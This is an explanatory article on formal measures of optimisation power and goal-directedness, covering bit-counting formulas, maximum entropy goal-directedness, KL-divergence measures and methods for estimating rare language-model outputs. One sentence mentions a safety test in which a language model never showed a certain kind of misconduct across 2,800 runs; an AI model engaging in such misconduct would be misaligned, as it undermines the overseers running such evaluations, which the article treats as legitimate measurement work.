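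In the switch example, specifying a setting takes 20 bits. If the recipient knows that at least 17 switches are on, only 1,351 settings are left, and specifying one takes 10.4 bits. This saves 9.6 bits, which equals the optimisation score. A single result therefore justifies ascribing the goal only if we can state the goal and the level of success in fewer than 9.6 bits, which is little more than one character of plain text. A hundred such results save 960 bits, and we still have to state the goal only once.

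Yudkowsky added the condition that no description without a goal does better. We could say that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads, but it is simpler to say that it always lands heads. Describing something by its goal helps when we can't predict its steps but can predict where they will lead, as with the drive to the airport. He accepted that this depends on who is predicting, since a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain as a mechanism and have no need to mention goals.

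*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and others, bases a statistical test on a similar comparison and illustrates it with three cases from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newtonian physics gives the shorter description of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still require an explanation of why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the network that chooses its moves, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

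The stone's motion can be described in terms of a goal. Under the principle of least action, a moving body takes, in simple cases, the path that minimises a quantity called action. Bodies follow that path more accurately than any person could find it, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the principle would count as infinitely intelligent. The principle is short and predicts the stone's motion perfectly. But Newton's laws are also short and make the same predictions, so by Yudkowsky's further condition there is no need to mention a goal.

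*Discovering Agents* (2022) makes two objections to the whole approach. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, whereas part of what we mean by a goal is that the system would have acted differently in other circumstances. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of when we can regard a system as an agent, notes that there are in general many ways to interpret the same system as one, so a good description need not be unique.

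### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, turned the idea into a formula. Take a candidate goal *U* and some beliefs about the environment. Find the shortest program that would do at least as well by that goal as the system does, and subtract the cost of stating the goal and the beliefs:

*g* = (length of the shortest program that does as well) − *K*(*U*) − (charge for the beliefs),

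where *K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the goal. The system's score is the highest *g* for any choice of goal and beliefs. If the goal is to do exactly what the system does, stating it takes about as many bits as the program itself, and *g* is close to zero. To score highly, a system needs a goal that is easy to state and hard to achieve.

For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, this is essentially Yudkowsky's formula with randomly chosen programs as the baseline. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the shortest program that does as well is long, a random program is unlikely to match it.

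The first term and *K*(*U*) are both uncomputable. We can find an upper bound for each, but subtracting one upper bound from the other doesn't give a bound on *g*. The estimate of *g* could therefore be too high or too low, and we would not know which. The formula also ignores running time. A short program can play perfect chess by trying every line to the end, so a specialist that plays perfect chess would score close to zero. Kosoy proposed a version that penalises the use of time and memory, but someone then has to choose the size of the penalties.

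*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the research programme, gives a later version called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. It measures roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a system contribute to making it an agent. Changing the reference machine alters the score by at most a fixed amount. Kosoy doesn't expect the measure to find a meaningful goal for a rock, but hopes the inferred goal will become stable for systems that score highly. Kosoy conjectured in the overview that if a system is ideal for two different utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. According to a later edit, this is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

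### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which a computer can calculate for small problems. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random. It restricts which goals are allowed instead of penalising complicated ones.

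The calculation needs a model of how something with a given goal would behave, even if it achieves that goal imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success, from the worst possible expected utility to the best. At each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still achieves that level. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming any behaviour that the goal doesn't explain.

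When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

*q*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*).

If β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β increases, better actions become more likely, and in the limit the policy always picks the best one. A negative β makes worse actions more likely. For a sequence of decisions, the formula also includes the value of what can happen later.

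The score is the predictive accuracy of the best policy in this set, minus that of a uniform guess:

MEG*ᵤ*(π) = max over *q* of E_π [ Σ ( log *q*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *n* is the number of actions available, the sum runs over all its decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. If we don't know the utility function, we choose a class of candidates, calculate the score for each, and take the highest:

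MEG(π) = max over *U* in the class of MEG*ᵤ*(π).

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. The paper uses natural logarithms; in bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1.

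Yudkowsky's formula, with a coin flip as the baseline, gives 1 bit for getting the cheese and nothing for missing it, so the 80% mouse averages 0.8 bits and a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5. MEG gives the random mouse zero, which removes the credit for luck. But it gives the full 1 bit to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

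Doubling all the utilities makes no difference, since halving β then gives the same policy. It would make a difference under the obvious alternative, which was to put the utility function straight into an existing method for inferring goals. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would then change the predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's preferences stay the same.

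MEG still has a baseline in which every action is equally likely. This is a convention, and it depends on how we divide up the actions. If we count four possible moves instead of two, and only one leads to the cheese, the perfect mouse scores 2 bits.

### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without going over a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. Its reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They calculated one score for this reward and another for the best-fitting utility function they could find with a small neural network.

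One experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four, using an optimal policy each time. The scores are in natural units, each equal to 1.44 bits.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls as the goal gets easier, until the last step, when it rises. The paper explains the fall by noting that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true one. In the first row, the best-fitting function scores lower than the true reward,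 which should be impossible if the network can represent that reward. However, the paper warns that the search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound, and the figure of 34.3 is an average over several runs that varied by about 2.6.

The other experiment replaced some of a policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting function. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were close to zero.

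The figure of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that follows the optimal policy at least nine times out of ten. This is probably because, under the model, an agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, whereas this agent is as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Some other utility function predicts its moves far better than the reward it was built to pursue. MEG can therefore show that a system behaves as if it had some goal without identifying the right one.

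The measure also can't always separate a final goal from a step towards it. The paper proves that if a system can affect a target only through intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. For example, an agent with a goal for next week will look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow.

### Limits and later criticism

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough, and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. The result also depends heavily on which variables the candidate goals can refer to. If they can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with the coin sequence. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the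 text it writes would not be very informative. If the goals leave out something the system optimises for, the score will be too low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their weaker examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour. Every policy then has the same expected utility, the most random one is the uniform guess, and MEG is zero. This seems right, since we can't learn from the mouse's movements whether it wants to reach the black hole.

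Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry, and in a maze with one piece of cheese all three goals would lead to the same movements. They also consider two mice that respond to each other. MEG treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, and methods that allow for the other mouse's reasoning become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.

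*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, uses measures of this kind to answer the objection that goals are only an interpretation. It accepts that the score depends on which candidate goals are considered, and argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. The reply is fair if people report the candidates along with the score, but it gives no rule for choosing the candidates.

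Testing the system in new environments could rule out some candidate goals. For example, offering a mouse a new piece of cheese could show whether it wants any cheese or only the original piece. Without such tests, an observer can learn only a limited amount from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

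Researchers who study language models often give the model a goal so that they don't have to infer one. They then have to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the abilities a task requires, such as judging the heights of blocks, and works out how well the model could do if it used them fully. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0, so a model can score 1 on a task it often fails. A score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged the model's abilities.

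Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model could have had a second goal or expected keys to be useful, and counting these moves does not show which.

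So they also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore judge a move by the goal position the model represents, which may differ from the actual one.

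## Other formulas for optimisation and a proof of their limits

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so a trivial gain and a huge one can get the same number of bits. When results are uncertain, the formula can even give the worse of two actions a higher average score. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely without the optimiser. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. It scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good and −log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.58. Another action flips a coin between the worst outcome and the best. Its expected utility is only 2, less than the 2.33 expected from doing nothing, but it averages 0.79 bits because the best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0.

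Their earlier post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, proposed a repair to the formula that counts utility as well as probability. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then scores the achieved outcome as −log₂ of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. In the example, the middle and best outcomes together supply all of the expected utility, so the middle outcome scores zero. The best outcome alone supplies 4/7 of it, so it scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits.

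But these scores depend on the worst outcome, even if it can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 changes them to 0.58 and 1.58. The post says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. Instead, the scores approach Yudkowsky's as the impossible outcome gets worse, because the differences between the other utilities matter less and less.

### Six conditions

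MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed what they wanted from a measure. In the table, *p* is the baseline, *a* and *b* are the probability distributions over outcomes that two actions produce, *u* is the utility function, and EU is expected utility.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuity | Tiny changes in the inputs never make the score jump | OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) is continuous in *p*, *a* and *u* |
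| 2. Scale | The unit of utility makes no difference | OP(*p*, *a*, *cu*) = OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) for *c* > 0 |
| 3. Shift | The zero of utility makes no difference | OP(*p*, *a*, *u* + *k*) = OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) |
| 4. Zero | No change in expected utility scores nothing | OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) = 0 if EU(*a*) = EU(*p*) |
| 5. Monotonicity | Higher expected utility scores more | OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) > OP(*p*, *b*, *u*) if EU(*a*) > EU(*b*) |
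| 6. Averaging | A mixture of two actions scores the average of their scores | OP(*p*, λ*a* + (1−λ)*b*, *u*) = λOP(*p*, *a*, *u*) + (1−λ)OP(*p*, *b*, *u*) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 |

Scaling or shifting a utility function shouldn't change the measure, because the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Averaging comes from an analogy with information theory, where each message carries a certain number of bits and a source has an average number of bits per message. The measure also had to be "interesting and not weird", which mainly meant that it shouldn't just restate expected utility.

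The six conditions allow nothing else. For a fixed baseline and utility function, let *v*(*x*) be the score of getting outcome *x* for certain. The score of any action is then, by averaging, the average of *v* over its possible outcomes, so *v* itself behaves like a utility function.

In the example, the middle outcome has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. The two must have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, we could make it very slightly worse and it would still score higher, by continuity, although its expected utility would now be lower, which monotonicity forbids. So *v*(middle) is three quarters of *v*(best) plus a quarter of *v*(worst). The same argument places every outcome between the worst and the best exactly where *u* places it, which means that *v* is *u* with a different zero and unit. The zero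 condition then sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility:

OP(*p*, *a*, *u*) = *s* × [EU(*a*) − EU(*p*)].

The positive number *s* can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action. It has to scale inversely with the utilities (halving when they all double), stay the same when we add a constant to all of them, and vary continuously. Any *s* like this meets all six conditions. (The theorem has to leave out utility functions that rate every outcome the same. Scaling a utility function down towards zero never changes its score, by condition 2, but at zero itself condition 4 makes the score drop to nothing.)

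### What the proof rules out

For any one problem, a measure that meets the conditions ranks and spaces actions exactly as expected utility does. Anything new in it must come from *s*, which matters only when comparing different problems. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accept that a clever choice of *s* might still be interesting, but describe the result as moderately strong evidence against finding the kind of measure they wanted.

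A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two measures of this form. The first measures the action's gain over the baseline in standard deviations, which gives 0.39 for the certain middle outcome and −0.20 for the coin flip. The second measures it as a share of the largest possible gain, which gives 0.4 and −0.2. Both fail in special cases, such as when the baseline is already certain to give the best outcome. The same commenter thought that anyone who wants to use utilities should give up measuring optimisation in bits.

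The proof doesn't rule out a measure in bits that breaks one of the conditions, and it is not obvious that a good measure should meet them all. Another commenter imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder. Someone in the thread replied that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who wants to measure how hard a result was to get can reject conditions 4 and 5. Yudkowsky's formula breaks both, along with continuity, and meets the other three.

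### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a way to put utility into bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Imagine a code that has short descriptions for worlds with a finished house on a certain plot, and long descriptions for worlds with only a pile of timber there. Building the house then shortens the description of the world. Wentworth showed that every utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a code like this. Give each outcome a probability

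*q*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best code for *q* uses −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits for outcome *x*, which equals log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*). Each extra unit of utility therefore saves α bits, and the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average description.

With α = 1, the three outcomes in the example take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The baseline averages 2.31 bits, so getting the middle outcome for certain takes 0.67 bits fewer and the coin flip takes 0.33 more. These differences equal the gain and loss in expected utility. If we double the utilities and keep α at 1, the reduction for the middle outcome doubles to 1.33 bits, although nobody's preferences have changed. The measure has the form that the theorem requires, with *s* = α, but it breaks the scale condition because α stays the same when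 the utilities change.

The same formula can be split into two parts with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the average number of bits wasted by describing outcomes from *P* with a code designed for *Q*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. An action's average description length is the entropy of its results (their unpredictability in bits) plus *D*(*a* ‖ *q*). In the example, the certain middle outcome and the coin flip are both 1.64 bits away from *q*, but the coin flip's description is 1 bit longer because its result is unpredictable. So Wentworth could describe maximising utility as making the world more predictable and making it look like a particular model.

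A commenter objected that the number of bits may have little to do with how much is at stake. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds and someone hates a random quarter of them. Avoiding those worlds narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits. Wentworth replied that this was an advantage, since such a large target takes little optimisation to hit, and that compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small.

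However, the 0.42 bits come from counting worlds, as in Yudkowsky's formula. If the hated worlds have utility 0 and the rest have utility 1, Wentworth's code saves α/4 bits on average compared with a random world. This can be any positive number, depending on α.

Ortega and Braun (2009) had already shown, in *A conversion between utility and information*, that the expected utility an agent achieves can equal the negative of an average code length. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) calls α a "conversion factor" between utility and information, and leaves its size arbitrary. One way to set α is to use whatever value best predicts the system's choices, as MacDermott and colleagues later did in their measure of goal-directedness. This requires data on how reliably the system chooses better options over worse ones, as well as on the results.

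### The rate of change of utility

Alex Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, wanted to measure optimisation at each moment. A rise in expected utility had to count as positive and a fall as negative. Altair also thought that a constant amount of optimisation should make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimisers use what they gain to improve themselves. The rate of change alone doesn't do this, and dividing it by expected utility gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative. That left

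OP = (rate of change of EU) / |EU|,

although Altair disliked the absolute value and called it ad hoc.

The larger problem is that the formula needs a natural zero for utility. If we apply it to the baseline and the result instead of two moments in time, getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.67/2.33 = 0.29. Adding 100 to every utility reduces this to 0.0065, so the formula breaks the shift condition. Altair suggested that zero could mean having no resources, since a system without any can't do anything, but this is a claim about optimisers that doesn't follow from a person's preferences between outcomes.

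Commenters disagreed with other parts of the proposal. One preferred to use the rate of change of expected utility on its own, and argued that exponential growth should require growing optimisation power. Another suggested dividing by the standard deviation of expected utility across the agent's possible actions, so that the result depends on neither the zero point nor the unit of the utility scale.

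### The least change that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up averaging, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel report. It asks how little one would have to change the baseline to get an equally good expected result:

OP = minimum of *D*(*p* ‖ *p*′) over all *p*′ with EU(*p*′) ≥ EU(*a*).

Taking the minimum gives an optimiser no credit for unnecessary changes. If a robot rearranges the whole house to find a pair of keys, it scores only for the smallest change that would have achieved an equally good result.

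Suppose there are only two outcomes, success and failure, and an action raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The smallest sufficient change is to 0.9 exactly, so the score is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

An action that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.13 bits. It could do this by flipping a coin to choose between leaving the chance at 0.5 and raising it to 0.9. If an action's score were the average of scores for its possible outcomes, this action would have to score 0.37 bits. We therefore can't define the score by scoring each outcome and taking the average.

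In the example with three outcomes, getting the middle outcome with certainty scores only 0.14 bits, because shifting the baseline from equal chances to one sixth, one third and one half is enough to reach an expected utility of 3.

The same minimum appears in bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) describes it as the key quantity, because it determines how many tries a gambler needs to rule out a poor machine as the best one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a lower bound on the number of tries for machines that either pay out or don't. Suppose one machine pays out half the time and another pays out 90% of the time. Any method that does well on all such problems must try the worse machine roughly 27 times in a million rounds. If the better machine pays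 out only 60% of the time, the figure is about 680. By analogy, Garrabrant's score measures how quickly we could tell, by watching the system without its optimiser, that it is worse than the optimised one.

This measure gives certain success an infinite score, so the program that always turns on all 20 switches scores the same as one that always turns on 200. Anything short of certainty gets a finite score. Starting from a 50% chance, reaching 99% scores 2.3 bits and reaching 99.9% scores 4.0. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence avoids the infinite score for certain success. From the same 50% chance, certain success then scores 1 bit, as in Yudkowsky's formula, and reaching 90% scores 0.53. However, the score is now infinite for any success that is impossible under the baseline.

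When expected utility falls, the measure is negative, and its size is the smallest change to the *new* distribution that would restore the baseline's expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that the combined measure meets every condition except averaging. This is true for gains but not for losses. The coin flip between worst and best, with an expected utility of 2, scores −0.020 bits. A 30% chance of the worst outcome and a 70% chance of the middle one has an expected utility of 2.1 but scores −0.023 bits, so the better action gets the lower score. Measuring a loss by the smallest change to the baseline that would do as badly corrects this.

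### Whether optimisation needs utilities at all

Altair later came to think a measure of optimisation should use only an ordering of states, which *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes as "emphatically not a utility function". A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up an ordering that ranks lower positions higher, and the ordering doesn't need to specify how much better each metre is. The draft also measures progress between two states by subtracting their scores, so going from 10 switches on to 17 is worth 9.6 − 0.8 = 8.8 bits. A further draft, *The optimization toolbox*, would reserve the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time.

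In a reply to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair said that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. Natural selection involves no such choice, because it just produces mutations, some of which die out.

This answers the original counterexample as long as each result is certain, since a higher-ranked outcome never scores fewer bits than a lower-ranked one. It works less well when results vary. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares two agents. One gets the best or third-best state with equal probability, and the other gets the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ordering doesn't determine which is the stronger optimiser. We could average their scores in bits, but that treats the bits as utilities. In the example with three outcomes, it means replacing utilities of 0, 3 and 4 with 0, 0.58 and 1.58,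 which is why the coin flip scores higher.

An ordering can still rank two systems with uncertain outcomes if one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level. Otherwise, the ordering alone is not enough. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends the use of orderings, but states that comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires a probability measure or even a utility function.

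### The data each formula needs

The table applies the four formulas to the same two actions, with α = 1 for description length and the original zero for the proportional change.

| Formula | Middle outcome for certain | Coin flip between worst and best | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the result | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | A ranking, the results, and the baseline chance of doing at least as well as each |
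| Description length saved | 0.67 bits | −0.33 bits | Average utility with and without the optimiser, and a chosen unit |
| Proportional change in utility | 0.29 | −0.14 | Average utility with and without the optimiser, and a chosen zero |
| Least KL divergence | 0.14 bits | −0.02 bits | The utility and baseline probability of every outcome, and the average utility achieved (for a loss, the full distribution of results) |

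If we already know the utilities, averages are fairly easy to estimate. In the example, 100 runs without the optimiser give the baseline's expected utility with a standard error of about 0.17. Comparing two actions by description length doesn't require a baseline, because the baseline cancels out. Garrabrant's measure requires much more information about the baseline, but for a gain it requires only one average from the optimised system.

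Utilities are often harder to obtain than probabilities. We can find a person's utilities by offering them gambles. If someone is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 3 for them on a scale from 0 to 4. We can't use this method for natural selection, because it can't choose between gambles. We can still rank organisms by how many surviving offspring they leave, and that ranking is enough for Yudkowsky's formula if we also have a baseline. For the other three formulas, we would have to supply the utilities ourselves.

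## Estimating small probabilities by sampling

When a system has too many outcomes to list, we can estimate an optimisation score by running the system repeatedly without the optimiser and counting how often the outcome is at least as good as the one reached with it.

### Plain sampling

If *k* out of *n* draws do at least as well as the result being scored, the estimated probability is *k*/*n* and the estimated score is −log₂(*k*/*n*). For rare successes, the standard error of the score is about 1.44/√*k* bits. With a hundred successes, the relative error of the probability is about 10% and the error of the score is about 0.14 bits, however improbable the result is.

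Getting a hundred successes is difficult when the probability is small. A 9.6-bit result needs about 78,000 draws, and a 40-bit result needs about 10¹⁴, which would take more than three years at a million draws a second. Accepting only four successes raises the error to 0.72 bits, and the 40-bit result still needs over four trillion draws.

If no draw succeeds, the formula gives an infinite score, but the data support only a lower bound. If the true probability were above three in a million, a million draws would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. A million failures therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the result is worth at least 18.3 bits. Doubling the number of failed draws raises this bound by only one bit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety test in which a language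 model never showed a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the same calculation, the misconduct is at least a 9.9-bit event under the conditions of the test.

### Splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with several more common ones. Any setting with at least 17 switches on also has at least 15 on and at least 12 on, so

P(≥17) = P(≥12) × P(≥15 given ≥12) × P(≥17 given ≥15).

The three factors are 25%, 8.2% and 6.2%. They contribute 1.99, 3.60 and 4.01 bits, which add up to 9.6.

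To estimate the factors, a program starts with a few thousand random settings and keeps those with at least 12 switches on. It copies these until it has as many settings as before. Then it flips switches at random in each copy, undoing any flip that takes the count below 12. After enough flips, the copies are as good as fresh random draws from the settings with at least 12 on, and the program can repeat the process for 15 and 17.

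With thorough shuffling, about 2,900 settings at each level give a 10% error in the final probability. The total is 8,800 settings instead of 78,000, not counting the flips. The saving is much larger for rarer results. Twenty levels of 2 bits each would reach a 40-bit result with about 120,000 settings instead of 10¹⁴.

Splitting needs intermediate levels that lead to the target. If the goal is to guess a password and every wrong guess is equally bad, there are none, and splitting is no better than plain sampling. Splitting can also miss part of the target. Suppose there are 20 switches, the best settings are all on and all off, and otherwise having more switches on is better. Two of the 2^20 settings are best, so the true score for the best result is 19 bits. A program that uses levels of 12, 15 and 17 switches on will almost always find only the setting with all switches on, and report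 about 20 bits. Running it again would usually give the same wrong answer.

### Importance sampling

Another way to see more successes is to draw from a different distribution *q*, in which they are common, and correct for the change. Each success counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the baseline, so outcomes that *q* produces too often count for less:

P(success) = average over draws from *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if *x* succeeds, otherwise 0].

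If we replace the fair coins with coins that turn each switch on 85% of the time, about 65% of draws have at least 17 on. About 200 draws are then enough to estimate the original probability with a 10% error.

Accuracy depends heavily on *q*. Coins that turn each switch on 99% of the time nearly always succeed, but they rarely produce a setting with exactly 17 switches on, and such settings account for 84% of the probability we want. Five out of six runs of 200 draws contain none of them, and the average estimate from those runs corresponds to 12.3 bits instead of the correct 9.6. A run that contains one gives about 7.4 bits. The method is unbiased, since the probability estimates average out correctly over many runs, but almost every single run is wrong by more than two bits.

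### Extrapolating the tail

The third approach fits a curve to ordinary results and uses it to estimate the probability of results that nobody has seen. The number of switches that are on averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2.24. A bell curve with these values gives 9.1 bits for 17 or more, which is only half a bit too low. For all 20 it gives 16.5 bits instead of 20. It also gives 21 or more switches a probability of about one in 750,000, although there are only 20. The curve fits well near 10, where most of the data are, but that is little evidence that it fits well at the top.

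### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling and extrapolation on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model read a random string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output the token it rated most likely to come next. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given token.

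Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random string, such as hexadecimal characters and Spanish words. For each kind and each model, they chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or about 17 to 30 bits. With random strings as the baseline, Yudkowsky's formula would give that many bits to a person who searched for and found a string that produced one of these tokens. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² strings of each kind, about 4.3 billion. They allowed each method only about 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would rarely produce any of these tokens.

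One importance-sampling method samples input tokens more often if they push the model towards the target, and treats each position in the string separately. The other takes a random walk through strings, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

They also tried two kinds of extrapolation. The simpler fits a bell curve to the gap between the model's rating of the target and its highest rating. The other splits the model's internal state for each sample into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

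The table converts their squared errors into typical errors in bits (the root mean square).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bell curve | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Recombined parts | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of four or more. Estimates from the recombined parts improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the two parts not really being independent.

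These figures also overstate the methods' accuracy. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates, partly because some were zero, with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite for an estimate of zero. They also corrected a bug in the code for recombining parts. Importance sampling now did worst on average, because it often found no string that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, which is an infinite score in bits.

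Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of this failure. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 binary digits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can immediately estimate its probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 256 bits.

Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting. They varied the model's internal state, the 512 numbers it computes just before it rates the tokens, rather than the text. They started with 2,000 of these states, kept the 40% that came closest to producing the target, then copied and shuffled them and repeated the process. Each round accounts for about 1.3 bits, so a token with a probability of 2^-30 (30 bits) takes about 23 rounds.

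Repeated runs for the same token typically differed by at most about 0.3 bits. The errors varied much more between tokens, with standard deviations between 2.3 and 10.3 bits depending on the model and the kind of string. The main cause seems to be the baseline, the formula for how likely each state is, which the method uses to shuffle the states. Parulekar and Liu used a fitted distribution, so the method estimates a token's probability under that distribution, which can differ from its probability for real strings. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal strings, switching to a bell curve, which makes extreme states rarer, increased the share of estimates that were at least a thousand times too low from 8% to 92%.

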